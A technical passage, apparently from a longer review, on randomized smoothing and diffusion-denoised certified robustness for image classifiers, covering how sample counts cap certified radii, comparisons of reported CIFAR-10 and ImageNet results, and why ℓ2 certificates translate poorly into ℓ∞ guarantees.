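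The second objective averages the losses, so a few draws with very high loss can dominate it. Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely noise draws. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on both draws, and another gives it 0.99 on one and 0.05 on the other. The average probabilities are 0.40 and 0.52, so only the first perturbation fools a system that averages probabilities. But the average losses are 0.92 and 1.50, so an attacker maximising average loss would choose the second perturbation, which fails. Cohen and colleagues had found attacks with this objective ineffective. Yoon and colleagues also averaged losses when they attacked Adaptive Denoising Purification, which averages probabilities, and this may have weakened their attack.

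Salman and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training, which raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5. Adversarial training alone does not prove that a network is robust, but these figures are certified because the researchers ran the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues on the trained networks.

### How the number of samples caps the radius

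Even if f returns the same class for every noisy copy, a finite sample can't show that p_A equals 1. After n identical answers, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.1%:

| Noisy copies per image | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
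| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

This cap explains the zeros in the CIFAR-10 table. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, no picture can have a certified radius of 1.0, however robust the system is. The 0% therefore doesn't mean that an attack of that size would succeed.

A small sample also reduces radii that are already below the cap. If 95% of the copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.25 with 100 copies and about 0.41 with 100,000.

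Yoon and colleagues also measured the certified accuracy of Adaptive Denoising Purification, which can serve as a smoothed classifier because it begins by adding Gaussian noise. They used 100 noisy copies of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. They report higher certified accuracy than Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.12 and similar accuracy at σ = 0.25.

With a 0.1% error rate, 100 copies can't certify any radius above 0.18 at the lower noise level or 0.375 at the higher one. The curves of Cohen and colleagues extend to 0.46 and 0.95, so the comparison can cover less than half of each range. Yoon and colleagues state the radius formula with p_A and p_B instead of bounds on them. If they inserted the observed shares, a picture with 100 identical answers would have an infinite radius, and the curve would be an estimate rather than a certificate. With 100 pictures, a result near 60% has a standard error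 of about 5 points.

These results can't be paired with the later ℓ2 attack on the same purifier, which left 73.32% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Even with a 5% error rate, 100 copies at σ = 0.25 certify a radius of at most 0.47, so the certified lower bound on accuracy at 0.5 is zero.

### Diffusion models as certified purifiers

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. The base classifier is the denoiser followed by an ordinary network, f(x) = f_clf(denoise(x)), and the theorem applies without change. Neither model needs retraining.

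The denoiser has to know how noisy its input is. Smoothing adds noise without the scaling in DiffPure's formula, so the system multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t and chooses the time t at which the amounts of noise match:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

The diffusion model uses a colour scale from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.25 becomes 0.5, and α_t is 0.8. Relative to the image, this is about 1.5 times as much noise as DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10.

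Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model once, rather than in many small steps as DiffPure does, and use its direct estimate of the clean picture. The result is blurrier, but ordinary classifiers label it correctly more often, probably because repeated random steps add more false detail. Using a single step also makes certification practical, although processing 100,000 copies of each picture still takes about two minutes at the reported speed of 825 pictures per second.

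All the CIFAR-10 results below use σ = 0.25. Fine-tuning means further training of the classifier on denoised pictures:

| Classifier | Original | Natural | Certified, r = 0.25 | Certified, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 95.2% | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 95.2% | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% |
| ViT, pre-trained on more data | 97.9% | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% |

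The purifier and noise lowered the WideResNet's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 11.4 points without fine-tuning and 9.3 points with it. On ImageNet, a larger classifier had 88.6% original accuracy, 82.8% natural accuracy and 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, where the previous best certified accuracy was 57%. At radius 3, however, the method's certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an older method, probably because the diffusion model generates content that was not in the original picture when the noise is very strong.

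The new method's lead on CIFAR-10 is less clear. At radius 0.25 it reaches 79.3%. Carlini and colleagues list 74.9% as the best result of Salman and colleagues at that radius, but Salman and colleagues themselves report 81%. Carlini and colleagues compared only noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so the 81% presumably comes from a lower noise level. At radius 0.5 the new method is ahead, with 65.5% against 63%.

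### Claims from 2023 to 2026

Later papers build on this approach. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model and reports better certified results than eight earlier methods. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on denoised pictures whose differences from ordinary ones most harm its performance, and claims the best results so far for diffusion-denoised smoothing.

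*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. An ℓ1 radius of 0.5 covers far fewer perturbations than an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so the 84.3% doesn't beat the 65.5% of Carlini and colleagues. It guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009.

The accuracy also falls unusually slowly, to 76.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best older method in the same table. To save time, the method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation and calculates how the noise affects the approximation. The result is a certificate for the real network only if the proof also accounts for the approximation error.

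### From ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ budgets

An ℓ2 certificate does cover some ℓ∞ attacks. If an attacker may change each of d numbers by up to ε, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is at most ε√d. A certificate with radius R therefore holds for every ℓ∞ budget below

$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The certified 65.5% at radius 0.5 should therefore be compared with accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, not with a leaderboard accuracy under ℓ∞ attack.

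Salman and colleagues certify 25% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which is just large enough to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The 25% is therefore a valid but weak lower bound on robust accuracy at that budget. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, Mądry's network scores 44.04% and Bartoldson's 73.71%, though these figures are upper bounds for different systems.

The converted guarantee is much weaker for larger pictures. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of only a third of a level per number, which are too small for an ordinary image file to store. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, but 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 1.0 can certify a radius of at most 3.2.

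Other kinds of noise can't remove this dependence on size. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as it does for Gaussian noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, the noise in almost every pixel has to grow in proportion to √d, so it eventually hides the content of large images.

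There are two ways to soften these limits. One is to add more noise to larger images, which Cohen and colleagues point out can tolerate it because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. If σ could grow as fast as √d, the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same. The other is to use more information about the base classifier in the proof. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives a similar limit for methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise, and mentions an algorithm that certifies larger radii by measuring more than that probability but is about 100 times slower.
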